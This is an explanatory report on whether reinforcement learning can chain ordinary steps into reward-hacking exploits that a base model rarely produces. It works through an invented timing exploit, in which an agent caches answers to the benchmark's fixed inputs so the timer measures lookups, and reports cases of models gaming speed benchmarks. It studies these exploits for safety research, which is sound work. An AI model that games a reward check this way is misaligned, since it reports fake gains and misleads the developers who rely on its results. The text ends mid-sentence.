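# Can reinforcement learning chain ordinary steps into exploits a base model would almost never produce?

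## Base models, reinforcement learning and a running example

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. Most then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a judge scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more probable. The scores only approximate what the developers want, and training sometimes leads to reward hacking, which *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, defines as obtaining reward without accomplishing the intended task. An exploit is a course of action that obtains reward in this way.

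Some exploits are a single odd move, such as answering a maths question with just a bracket, which a faulty grader accepts. Others take several moves. Before training, the model may have made each of these moves fairly often, but almost never all of them in one attempt. Whether reinforcement learning can assemble such an exploit depends on how the model's probabilities combine over a long attempt and how training changes them.

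Here, "base model" means the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion. A chatbot that has already gone through one round of training is therefore the base model for the next round.

### From next tokens to trajectories

A model writes one token at a time. At each position its last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that are all above zero and add up to one. The software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text. The full sequence from one attempt is a trajectory. Its probability, as *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) sets out, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens already written. For a prompt $x$ and a response made up of the tokens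 $w_1$ to $w_n$, that gives

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid x) = P(w_1 \mid x) \times P(w_2 \mid x, w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_n \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{n-1}).$$

The formula is the chain rule of probability, in which the chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A times the chance of B given A. Each factor in the product is conditional on what the model has already written, so the formula does not assume that tokens are independent. For example, a line of code that opens a file might have a probability of 0.02 on a blank page and 0.9 just after a comment announcing it.

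We can multiply the conditional probabilities of steps in the same way whether a step is a token, a piece of reasoning or a tool call, as Asadulaev, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) do in *Tropical Reinforcement Learning*. A larger step covers many wordings, so the probability of "add a cache" is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways to write one.

An agent is a model that acts through tools, so its trajectories also contain text that the model did not write. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop for a model with a code sandbox. At each turn the model produces either reasoning or code. The sandbox runs any code and returns an observation, such as printed output or an error message. The observation is added to the history, and the next step is conditional on that longer history. The probability of the whole trajectory, called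 the joint probability, is a product of factors from both the model and the environment. If the environment always responds to the same action in the same way, the joint probability is the product of the model's step probabilities alone.

### One round of training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the outcome. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. Its method kept the objective of earlier training on human preferences but replaced the reward model, a network that predicts what people will like, with a verification function. This function might compare a final answer with the known one or run a set of tests.

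*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company trained the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. Each training step used 32 questions, and the model made 16 attempts at each. Rules scored every attempt for a correct result and the required format. The algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), then calculated each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the mean reward of the 16 attempts at the same question, divided by their standard deviation. The update made the model more likely to produce the text of attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to produce the text of those with a negative advantage. Over 10,400 steps, the model's average score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

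Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds. The success gets an advantage of a little under 4, and each of the 15 failures gets about −0.25. If half the group succeeds, each success gets about 1 and each failure about −1. A rare success is therefore reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the verifier's reward for that question does not change the model.

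This scheme uses an outcome reward, which comes at the end and covers the whole attempt. As Cheng and colleagues explain, the algorithm gives every token in the attempt the same advantage. It doesn't identify which steps led to the reward, so it reinforces a useless detour in a successful attempt as much as the decisive move. Many recipes also subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. They usually measure this drift with the KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution departs from another.

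Reinforcement learning gets no direct signal from an attempt that the model never samples. Asadulaev and colleagues mainly criticize standard methods for crediting a trajectory only after the model has produced all of it in a single attempt, even if every part has already appeared in separate attempts. Training can still affect unsampled attempts indirectly, because all the probabilities come from one network. An update that makes a step more likely in one context usually changes its probability in similar contexts too, including some that no attempt has yet reached.

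### A timing exploit in six routine steps

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A coding agent has to speed up a function, and it gets a higher reward for a shorter measured running time. The timing script opens a new process, loads the agent's module, starts the clock, calls the function once on each of a fixed list of inputs, and stops the clock. Loading has a separate time limit. The reward depends on the last timing the agent ran.

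| Step | Ordinary reason for it | Part in the exploit | Joint probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the timing script | Learn what the benchmark measures | Reveals the fixed inputs | 0.1 |
| Add a cache | Avoid repeating work | Provides a store for answers | 0.01 |
| Key the cache by the inputs | Return the right answer for each input | Matches stored answers to the timed calls | 0.001 |
| Fill the cache when the module loads | Spare the first user a wait | Moves the work to before the clock starts | 0.0001 |
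| Save the results to disk | Keep them for the next session | Brings loading under its time limit | 0.00001 |
| Rerun the timing | Check the effect of the change | Records the short time that earns the reward | 0.000001 |

A reviewer would approve any one of these steps without comment. Together, they make the timer measure how long the program takes to look up stored answers, while the function remains as slow as before on any new input. An attempt gains nothing unless it includes all six steps.

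Each step has a conditional probability of 0.1, so one in ten of the attempts that reach a step take it. The joint probability of all six steps is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. (The example ignores other orders of the same steps, which would add a little to the total.) In ten thousand attempts, the base model would have about a 1% chance of producing the chain at least once.

The numbers are made up, but similar exploits have been seen in practice. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to write faster code for graphics processors, with speed as the reward. Some of the resulting programs stored results under the input's memory address and returned the stored answer when that address was reused. The correctness check tolerated small differences, and a few of these programs passed. In the same project, 82 of 250 programs moved work to parallel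 streams that the timer did not measure. In *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025), a model in training earned inflated rewards by adding a standard Python cache that stored results between repeated runs.

Benchmark designers now guard against this. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) starts a new process for every repetition, so that results left in memory by one run can't speed up the next. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) changes the inputs between repetitions. When its developers relaxed that rule, one model's code achieved a 5,309-fold speed-up by caching, compared with a 20-fold speed-up on new inputs. None of these accounts includes the probability that the starting model would have written the same code, so they make the example plausible but don't establish how rare such a chain is in practice.

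### What sampling can reveal

The standard way to find out what a model can do is to sample it many times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, write it,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

The 1% above is this formula with $p$ at one in a million and $k$ at 10,000.

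A model's strict support is every output to which it gives a probability above zero. This concept is nearly useless for language models, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so every sequence of tokens is possible. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses empirical support, which includes only outputs with a probability above a small cutoff, chosen so that a finite number of samples would be likely to include them. The paper defines empirical support over correct solutions, but "correct" in its formula means whatever the reward function accepts, so a successful exploit counts as correct. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) uses "effective" for much the same idea and cautions that a finite sample cannot distinguish a trajectory of probability zero from one of very small probability.

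Wang and colleagues use a rule of thumb that if $n$ attempts produce no successes, the true rate is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Ten thousand attempts without the timing exploit therefore rule out only rates above 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the chain's actual rate of one in a million. Lowering the bound to that rate would take about three million attempts, all without the exploit. With a budget of ten thousand attempts, the chain is within the base model's strict support but outside its empirical support.

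### The dispute, and what a clean sample is worth

Researchers disagree about what RLVR adds to a base model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, conclude that the reasoning paths of trained models already lie within the base model's sampling distribution, so training only changes how often they appear. Wu and colleagues find that gains in empirical support are rare. Wang and colleagues argue instead that making single steps more reliable lets the model complete whole solutions that the base model practically never completed. This is composition, which means joining known steps so that later ones use the results of earlier ones. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, prove that the result depends on both the task and the base model, and Qu holds that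 the general question has no answer until someone specifies what the base model can do on the task at hand. The disagreement is partly over words. If the base model had a one-in-a-million chance of producing the timing exploit, someone who thinks training only reweights can say the model already had it, while someone who thinks training composes can reply that nobody would ever have seen it.

For the safety of a training run, the wording matters less than how well a developer can predict exploits from the base model's samples. Ten thousand attempts without an exploit would be strong reassurance if training could only amplify what a modest sample already contains, but they are weak evidence if it can join ordinary steps into a chain that the sample had almost no chance of containing. Training also draws far more attempts than a typical audit would. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps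 of 512 attempts come to about 5.3 million, and a chain with a constant probability of one in a million would turn up about five times in that many. This comparison somewhat overstates the risk, because those attempts were spread over a large set of questions, with 16 or 32 attempts at a typical question, and a given exploit may work on only a few of the questions.

Experiments with simpler exploits give mixed evidence. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes and looked for the first training step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. The hacking rate before training did not determine how soon a model reached that step. Some models that hacked more at first took longer to reach it, and a model that hardly hacked at first could find the exploit and amplify it quickly.

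In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) had more success at prediction. They trained a small model against a language-model judge that accepted certain junk answers, such as a lone "{". For each junk answer, they multiplied the rate at which the starting model produced it by the rate at which the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where an exploit took hold, the one with the highest product took hold first. Sampling the starting model can therefore help predict which exploit will emerge first, at least when the exploit is one short string that the model already produces at a measurable rate. To get such rates, the researchers had to plant the strings by fine-tuning. Before this fine-tuning, the model had produced junk of this kind in 19 of 174,760 responses. In control runs without planted strings, that rarity prevented exploitation for the full 300 training steps.

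The forecast also covered only the first exploit. In a follow-up, each run had two planted strings. In four of the runs, the strings were chosen so that the judge accepted the less frequent one more readily. By the end of three of those four runs, that string had replaced the one that led early on. By then, training had changed the model from the one that Lyu and colleagues had sampled.

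## When a chain of ordinary steps is improbable

There are 635,013,559,600 different 13-card hands, so the odds of being dealt any particular one are about 1 in 635 billion. Every deal produces one of these hands, and Econlib's *selective coincidences* uses the figure to illustrate how often we overlook wildly improbable events. Text from a language model is similar. GPT-2 Small, an early model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token outputs (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*). An agent's trajectory can run to thousands of tokens, so the base model had almost no chance of producing that exact text, whatever it contains.

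A tiny joint probability therefore doesn't distinguish the timing exploit from an honest attempt to speed up the function. To call the exploit meaningfully improbable, we have to define which trajectories count as the exploit and what the model would usually have done instead.

### One sequence or many

In probability theory, an event is a set of outcomes. The timing exploit is an event in this sense. It includes every trajectory that makes the timer measure a lookup of stored answers, whatever the variable names, comments or order of the edits. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, write the probability of a behaviour $S$ as a sum over all the transcripts $y$ that show it:

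$$p(S) = \sum_{y \in S} p(y).$$

Their data show that a behaviour can occur at a measurable rate even when the exact wording of a response hardly ever recurs. They drew 50 million responses, each at most 50 tokens long, from a small model for each of 20 prompts, and searched them for behaviours such as swearing. When the prompt asked what "get sandbagged" means, the model swore in about 56 of every million responses. For each of 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, they also set aside 250 responses that showed the behaviour. None of these appeared among the training examples they took from the same collection.

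Asadulaev and colleagues point out that this gap can be arbitrarily large. If a model has $n$ successful continuations, each with probability $1/n$, it is certain to succeed however large $n$ is. So if a developer finds an exploit in a trained model's transcript and computes the base model's probability of writing that transcript, the result is only a lower bound on the base model's probability of producing the exploit. The true probability may be many orders of magnitude higher.

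In the running example, the agent could key the cache, fill it and save it to disk in any order. If each of the six orders has a probability of one in a million, the exploit has a probability of six in a million. The probability is higher still if the exploit is defined as any trick that shortens the measured time without speeding up the function. That definition also covers moving work to parallel streams that the timer doesn't measure, as programs in the CUDA-L1 project did. Researchers could make an exploit look rare by defining it narrowly, so they should choose the definition before they measure the probability.

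### Surprisal, entropy and typical sequences

Long products of probabilities are easier to handle as sums. The surprisal of an outcome with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits. UMSL's *Examples of Surprisal* lists one bit for correctly calling a coin toss, two bits for getting two heads from two coins, and about 24 bits for winning a lottery. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the surprisal of a trajectory is the sum of the surprisals of its steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. A step with a probability of 0.1 has a surprisal of 3.32 bits, so the six steps of the timing exploit add up to 19.9 bits, about the same as twenty heads in a row.

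Entropy is the average surprisal of a choice, with each option weighted by its probability. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory, writes it as

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

A choice among ten equally likely options has an entropy of 3.32 bits, while a choice between two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because the likelier option carries 0.15 bits and occurs nine times out of ten.

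Shannon then proved that if a source has an entropy of $H$ bits per symbol, its sequences of a large enough length $N$ fall into two groups. The first group has a total probability as close to zero as we like, and every sequence in the second has a surprisal close to $H$ bits per symbol. For most purposes, then, we can treat the source as if it had only $2^{HN}$ sequences, each with probability $2^{-HN}$. Information theorists now call this result the asymptotic equipartition property, and they call the second group the typical set.

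Joudeh's (2021) lecture notes, *Asymptotic Equipartition Property*, illustrate the property with a bent coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A typical long run of tosses contains about 10% tails. The most probable run is all heads, but it is not typical because it contains no tails. Over 1,000 tosses, the all-heads run has a surprisal of about 152 bits, compared with about 469 bits for a typical run.

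Shannon's theorem assumes a source whose statistics stay the same over time, but a language model's probabilities change with every token it writes. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves a version without that assumption. As a model generates a longer text, the text's surprisal per token approaches the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions. In tests on text generated by GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the surprisal stayed within two standard deviations of this prediction. When Llama was given text from other sources, the surprisal was several standard deviations too high for a recent magazine article. It was several too low for an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland*, apparently because the model had memorized the book.

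Any particular long trajectory is improbable, just as any particular hand of cards is, so low probability alone does not make an exploit surprising. An honest trajectory has a surprisal (negative log probability) about equal to the entropy of its choices. The exact sequence of steps in an exploit is surprising only if its surprisal is well above that entropy. Reaching the exploit by any route is surprising only if few of the likely trajectories achieve it.

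### The timing exploit with and without a usual alternative

In the running example, each of the six steps has a probability of 0.1. The meaning of "improbable" depends on how the model divides the other 0.9, which the example doesn't specify.

Suppose the agent has ten equally likely options at each of the six points, such as adding a cache, replacing a loop or choosing a faster library. Each of the million possible paths then has a probability of one in a million. The exploit path is as likely as any other, and its surprisal of 19.9 bits equals the entropy of the distribution over paths. The exploit is rare because only one path leads to it. If a thousand paths did, the exploit would occur about once in a thousand attempts, even though each path would be as improbable as before.

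Now suppose that each step competes with one usual alternative whose probability is 0.9, and that these odds hold whatever the agent did earlier. The alternative might be to edit the function directly and leave the cache alone. The path that takes the usual option every time has a probability of $0.9^6$, or about 0.53, and the exploit path is about 530,000 times less likely. The average surprisal of an attempt is 2.8 bits, and about 98% of attempts include at most two of the unusual steps. The exploit needs all six, and each adds 3.17 bits more surprisal than the usual step would have, which makes the exploit the least likely of the 64 possible paths.

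An older measure makes the same distinction in a single number. Cook (2024), in *A surprising result about surprise index*, describes the surprise index that the mathematician Warren Weaver proposed in 1948. It divides the average probability of an outcome (the sum of the squared probabilities) by the probability of the outcome that happened:

$$S_i = \frac{\sum_j p_j^2}{p_i}.$$

If all outcomes are equally likely, the index is 1 however many there are, so an outcome can be rare without being surprising. With ten equal options per step, the exploit path scores 1. If each step instead has a usual alternative, the exploit path scores about 304,000 and the usual path scores 0.57. The index also depends on how we group the outcomes. If we record only whether the attempt contained the exploit, the case with ten equal options has two outcomes, and the exploit path scores almost a million instead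 of 1.

The phrase "individually probable" fits the steps better when the agent has ten equally likely options. Each option's probability of 0.1 is not high, but no other option is more likely. The phrase is wrong when there is a usual alternative that the model takes nine times out of ten. The less likely step is then ordinary only in the weaker sense that a few dozen samples from that point would almost certainly include it.

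A stricter reading would require each step to have a probability above one half. Six such steps always have a joint probability above 1 in 64, so no six-step exploit could be both probable at every step and rare as a whole. A joint probability of one in a million takes about 20 steps at 0.5, 132 steps at 0.9 or 1,375 steps at 0.99. Mudireddy and colleagues report that Llama assigned a probability of about 99% to each successive token of the *Alice* excerpt, yet they expect that a sample from the model would depart from the book after only about 100 tokens. A chain can therefore be probable at every step and improbable overall, but only if it is long. Such a chain would also be easy to find, because software that always picked the most probable step would follow the whole chain on its first attempt.

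Length also makes exploits harder to spot by their probability. Suppose an agent takes 60 steps, each with a 0.9 probability of the usual option and a 0.1 probability of an unusual one. On average it takes six unusual steps, and about 17% of attempts contain exactly six. If the exploit consists of six particular unusual steps and the agent takes the usual option at the other 54, the whole trajectory has a surprisal of 28.1 bits, which equals the entropy, or average surprisal, of a 60-step attempt. A monitor that checked only the total would not flag it. The exploit is still rare, because it requires one specific placement of the six unusual steps out of about 50 million. This calculation suggests that a normal total is weak evidence of normal behaviour.

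### What makes a step ordinary

A step can be common in general but rare at the point where the exploit needs it. Plus' *Information is surprise* gives the example of "invasion", which appears about 19 times per million words in a large collection of British English but is much less surprising after "military" than after "alien". Similarly, many programs save results to disk, but an agent may seldom do so just after building a cache for a function that runs in milliseconds. Conversely, an agent rarely reruns a benchmark at a random moment but very often does so after changing the code.

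The general frequency of a step is the share of all attempts that include it. General frequencies are easy to collect, but they only loosely limit the probability that an attempt includes every step in a chain. If each of six steps occurs in 10% of attempts, the share of attempts with all six can be anything from zero, if two of the steps never occur together, to 10%, if the same attempts always contain all six. Multiplying the frequencies gives one in a million, which is correct if the steps are independent and otherwise only by coincidence.

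Joudeh's notes cover the same problem for long sequences, where two sequences can each be typical while the pair is not. If someone draws a sequence separately from each of two related sources, the chance that the two look like a matching pair shrinks exponentially with their length. Similarly, a code reviewer who opens one file at a time sees an ordinary cache and an ordinary timing run, and can't tell from either one alone that the combination is unusual.

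Multiplying the success rates of individual steps works reasonably well on some tasks. Wang and colleagues do this under an explicit assumption of independence, so that five steps with success rates of 0.3 give a joint rate of 0.0024. They tested the method on invented systems of algebra, with problems of two to five operations. For each problem, they measured the model's success rate on every operation separately, supplying the correct result of the previous one, and compared the product of these rates with its success rate on the whole problem. The correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.96, so problems with a higher product tended to have a higher success rate, but this doesn't show that the two numbers are equal. They also prompted the model to do the whole calculation, so it attempted every operation. Nobody asks the agent in the running example to beat the timer, and whether it attempts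 the later steps may depend heavily on why it took the earlier ones.

How ordinary each step looks also depends on the size of the steps. Dividing a trajectory into larger or smaller steps doesn't change its joint probability. Shannon similarly required that his measure of entropy stay the same when one choice is split into several successive ones. For instance, an option with a probability of 1/3 can be split into a choice with probability 1/2 followed by one with probability 2/3. Suppose, for simplicity, that the timing exploit can be written in only one way, which takes 600 tokens.

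| Unit of analysis | Number of steps | Average probability of a step |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 600 | 0.977 |
| Tool call | 6 | 0.1 |
| Subgoal of three tool calls | 2 | 0.001 |
| Whole exploit | 1 | 0.000001 |

(The averages are geometric means, so multiplying them together gives the joint probability.) The same exploit can be described as a series of highly probable steps if we count tokens, or as two rare steps if we count subgoals. Almost any trajectory consists mainly of probable steps when divided finely enough, because most tokens just complete a word or line of code that the model has already begun. For agents, the tool call is a sensible default unit because the environment responds to each call and a monitor can inspect it before it takes effect.

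An average can also hide a single improbable token. A chain of 600 tokens has the same average if 599 are certain and one has a probability of one in a million. In that case, the model has made one very unusual choice and then carried it out.

### When one plan links the steps

Now change the running example so that the steps have a common cause. In one attempt in a thousand, the agent adopts the plan of beating the timer. Once it has this plan, it takes each of the six steps with a probability of 0.8. The joint probability of the plan and all six steps is

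$$0.001 \times 0.8^6 \approx 0.00026,$$

or about 260 times the naive product of one in a million.

The overall frequency of each step would not reveal the difference. If each step still occurs in 10% of all attempts, and attempts with the plan are very rare, then the other attempts must include each step about 9.9% of the time. We can assume the steps are independent in those other attempts. Counting each step separately would give six frequencies of 0.1, just as if there were no plan, but the frequencies in context would be very different.

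| Step | Share of all attempts that include it | Share of attempts with every earlier step that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the timing script | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Add a cache | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Key the cache by the inputs | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Fill the cache when the module loads | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| Save the results to disk | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| Rerun the timing | 0.1 | 0.78 |
| Product of the column | 0.000001 | 0.00026 |

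The shares in the right-hand column rise because each step filters the attempts. Few agents without the plan get through the first four steps, so most of the remaining agents have it. The naive product is wrong because it multiplies general frequencies instead of these conditional ones.

If the model sometimes follows this plan, ten thousand attempts would have about a 93% chance of containing the exploit at least once, compared with 1% in the original example. The exploit is now within the base model's empirical support, which it wasn't before, even though the overall frequency of each step hasn't changed.

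Shannon called a source with this structure a mixed source. It picks one of several component sources at the start, with fixed probabilities, and then produces symbols only from that component. The analogy is loose because a real agent can abandon a plan or form one halfway through, but its early choice of plan similarly makes its later choices correlated.

One step can also make a later step less likely. An agent that has added a cache may run the tests, see them pass and stop before saving anything to disk. If 10% of all attempts save to disk, but only 1% of those that fill a cache at loading time do, the exploit is ten times rarer than the product of the steps' separate probabilities.

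We can find where the rarity lies by tracking the probability that the event will eventually occur given the trajectory so far, which Yang and colleagues define for every prefix of the trajectory. In the original example, this probability starts at one in a million and grows tenfold with every step. If the agent instead writes its plan down in its reasoning, the probability jumps from about 0.00026 to 0.26 when the plan appears, and each later step multiplies it by only 1.25. The plan accounts for 10 of the exploit's 11.9 bits of surprisal, so most of the rarity lies in one decision, which the six steps then carry out fairly reliably.

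When all six steps appear together, they are strong evidence of a plan. With the numbers above, about 99.6% of the attempts that contain the full chain involve a plan. Maguire, Moser and colleagues argue in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* that people find an observation surprising when it undermines the model they were using and points to a different cause, not merely when it is improbable. On their account, an auditor who sees the full chain should doubt that the steps were independent before concluding that a one-in-a-million accident occurred.

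### Estimating the probability of the whole exploit

Multiplying general frequencies is unreliable, so the best evidence is a direct estimate of the event's probability. Plain sampling would take millions of attempts for the timing exploit. A more efficient method starts 100 attempts, keeps the ten or so that take the first step, makes ten copies of each and lets the copies continue. Six rounds of this give a rough estimate of a one-in-a-million probability from about 600 partial attempts. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) develops a method of this general kind. It samples only from the original model and regularly shifts more of the sampling to prefixes that the model's internal activity suggests are more likely to lead to the event.

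Copying prefixes works poorly if the first batch misses a rare plan. In the example with the plan, there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 initial attempts has it. If none does and the plan doesn't appear later, all the copies lack it, and the estimate comes out near one in a million, about 260 times too low.

Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, then sample from the copy. To correct for the change, they weight each sample by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the copy. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$ in their most easily checked setting, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. However, the copy may concentrate on a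 few routes to the event and miss others, and the samples then won't show what is missing.

An estimate that leaves out some routes to an exploit is usually too low, which makes the exploit look more novel than it is. Xun and colleagues compared several ways of generating examples of rare behaviour and found none that was both efficient and faithful to the original model, even for responses of at most 50 tokens. Agent trajectories are far longer, so estimates for them call for caution. The research group EleutherAI has nonetheless estimated the probabilities of rare exploits, and its results are part of the evidence on how observed reward exploits arise.

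### A checklist for compositional novelty

An exploit is compositionally novel, relative to a base model and a sampling budget, if the model readily takes each step in the place where the exploit needs it but is unlikely to produce the whole exploit within the budget. To support that label, a researcher should do the following:

1. Name the base model, the prompt, the tools, the sampling settings and the number of attempts in the budget. A chain that is novel for ten thousand attempts may be routine for ten million.
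2. Define the exploit by what it achieves, and count every wording and route that achieves it. The probability of one transcript is only a lower bound.
3. Choose the size of a step before measuring anything, and keep to it.
4. Measure each step after the earlier steps of the exploit, using prefixes that the base model wrote itself. Report the probability of the usual alternative as well, and state the lowest probability that still counts as ordinary.
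5. Estimate the probability of the whole event directly. If the only available figure is a product of general frequencies, leave the question open.
6. Check whether one decision accounts for most of the surprisal. If it does, the exploit depends on a rare idea, and calling it a combination of ordinary steps is misleading.

With a budget of ten thousand attempts and a threshold of 0.1 for an ordinary step, the original timing exploit is compositionally novel if other routes add little to its probability. The version with a shared plan is not, because the base model would probably produce it within the budget and because most of its surprisal comes from the decision to beat the timer. If that decision had a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the exploit would be well outside the budget but still not compositionally novel.

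## How training can reach a rare chain, and when it cannot

The base model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the timing exploit. Reinforcement learning from this model may never find the exploit in one run and make it routine in another, depending on how the reward function scores incomplete versions, which other tasks the model practises, and what the algorithm does with the useful parts of failed attempts.

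### When only the complete chain earns a reward

Suppose an attempt earns a reward of 1 if it contains all six steps and 0 otherwise. The first success then takes a million attempts on average. With groups of 16 attempts, only about one group in 62,500 contains a success at first, and the other groups have no effect on the model.

After training finds the chain once, the updates still have to make it likely. Asadulaev and colleagues calculate how many updates this takes for a simplified chain, in which each step has one adjustable score and a wrong step ends the attempt. To rule out bad luck in sampling, they assume that every update uses the exact average over all possible attempts. For six steps that each start with a probability of 0.1, and a learning rate of 1, their formula gives more than 57,000 updates to double the chain's probability. Progress is this slow because ordinary training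 raises the average reward, and a chain that almost never occurs contributes almost nothing to that average. If the algorithm instead raises the logarithm of the success rate, five updates bring every step to a probability of at least one half. GRPO is closer to the slow case, because the extra weight it gives to a lone success in a group is a small correction for a one-in-a-million chain.

The chain's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, so anything that makes the separate steps more common makes the whole chain much more likely. If training doubles the probability of each step from 0.1 to 0.2, the six-step chain becomes 64 times as likely.

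### When each correct step improves the odds

Barzilai and colleagues ask when a reward for the final result can teach a model the right intermediate steps. In their theory, a solution has a fixed number of steps, and at each one the model picks from several operations it already knows. Training changes how often it picks each operation, but not what the operation does. The algorithm samples attempts until it has a batch of successes, then makes the choices in those successes more likely.

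They define the task-advantage ratio of an operation at a given step as

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{the model picks the operation})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{the model picks something else})}.$$

The paper proves that one update changes the model's raw score for the operation, on average, by

$$\eta\gamma^2 \, P(\text{pick} \mid \text{success}) \, \bigl(1 - P(\text{pick})\bigr) \left(1 - \frac{1}{\rho}\right),$$

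where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is a fixed scale. Only the last factor can be negative, so the score rises if $\rho$ is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The whole expression also equals $\eta\gamma^2$ times the difference between $P(\text{pick} \mid \text{success})$ and $P(\text{pick})$. In other words, an operation becomes more likely if it is more common among successes than among attempts in general. A harmless detour has a ratio of 1. A single successful attempt may reinforce it, but over many attempts the effect averages out.

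The main theorem assumes that the correct operation at every step has a ratio of at least $1 + \alpha$, for some margin $\alpha$ above zero, and that every wrong operation has a ratio below 1. Both conditions must hold throughout training. For a chain of $S$ steps, the model then reaches a success rate of at least $1 - \epsilon$, with high probability, after

$$T = \left\lceil \frac{C \, (1 + 1/\alpha) \, S^2 \log(S/m)}{m^2} \right\rceil$$

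updates. Here $C$ is a constant, and $m$ is the smaller of $\epsilon$ and the lowest initial probability of a correct step. Apart from the logarithm, the number of updates grows with the square of the chain's length, not exponentially.

This bounds the number of updates but not the number of attempts, because the procedure keeps resampling until it has the successes it needs. In the all-or-nothing version of the timing exploit, an attempt that lacks any of the six steps never succeeds, so every correct step has an infinite ratio, which is the best case for the theorem. Even so, each success in the batch takes a million attempts at the start of training. The batch must also grow with the square of the length, so the total number of successes the proof requires grows roughly with the fourth power of the length.

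### Six steps and sixty

The theory is more useful for exploits when an incomplete chain sometimes earns a reward. Barzilai and colleagues analyse a case in which each wrong step multiplies the chance of success by a factor $\lambda$, which we can read as the chance of surviving that mistake. The correct operation then has a ratio of $1/\lambda$, so the smallest margin along the chain is at least $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$ and doesn't shrink as the chain gets longer.

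Suppose the model takes each correct step with probability 0.1, and each wrong step ends the attempt with probability 0.5. The attempt therefore continues past each step with probability $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$. The success rate over six steps is $0.55^6$, or about 2.8%, so a success takes about 36 attempts. Each correct step appears in 18% of successes but only 10% of all attempts, so training makes it more likely.

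| Probability of each correct step | Success rate, six steps | All six steps correct | Success rate, sixty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8% | 0.0001% | $3 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| 0.3 | 7.5% | 0.07% | $6 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| 0.5 | 18% | 1.6% | $3 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| 0.9 | 74% | 53% | 4.6% |

At first, almost none of the rewarded six-step attempts contain the full chain, but they still provide enough information to improve every step. As the steps improve, the full chain becomes common. The model can start learning before it ever samples the full chain, so the base model's one-in-a-million probability of producing it isn't an obstacle.

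With sixty steps, each correct step is exactly as over-represented among successes as before, but a success now takes almost four quadrillion attempts, so in practice there are none to learn from. Under the theorem, growing the chain from six steps to sixty increases the number of updates only about a hundredfold, ignoring the logarithm. The theorem does not count the search for the first success, which accounts for nearly all of the difficulty.

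The bound is also too loose to predict how many updates training will need. With the constants in the proof, it allows almost three million updates for the six-step case at a target success rate of 90%. It is more useful for showing how the number of updates grows with chain length. The bound grows quadratically, and simulations in the same paper show the same growth.

Whether an exploit has partial payoffs depends on the details of the reward. The timing exploit as described has none. But suppose an agent stores answers for only a tenth of the inputs and can do so within the time limit for loading. The measured time then falls by about a tenth, without any file on disk. If the reward increases with speed, this shorter chain earns some reward, and training can build on it. If the reward instead depends on a pass mark that only the complete exploit meets, the shorter chain earns nothing extra.

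### Successes that teach little or teach the wrong thing

Frequent successes don't guarantee learning either. Barzilai and colleagues illustrate this with parity, a standard hard problem in learning theory. The input is a list of $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of a secret subset of them. The model goes through the list and includes or skips each number. If it makes even one wrong choice, its final answer is right exactly half the time.

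A correct choice therefore helps only when all the other $d - 1$ choices are correct as well. If the model starts by choosing at random, the margin is

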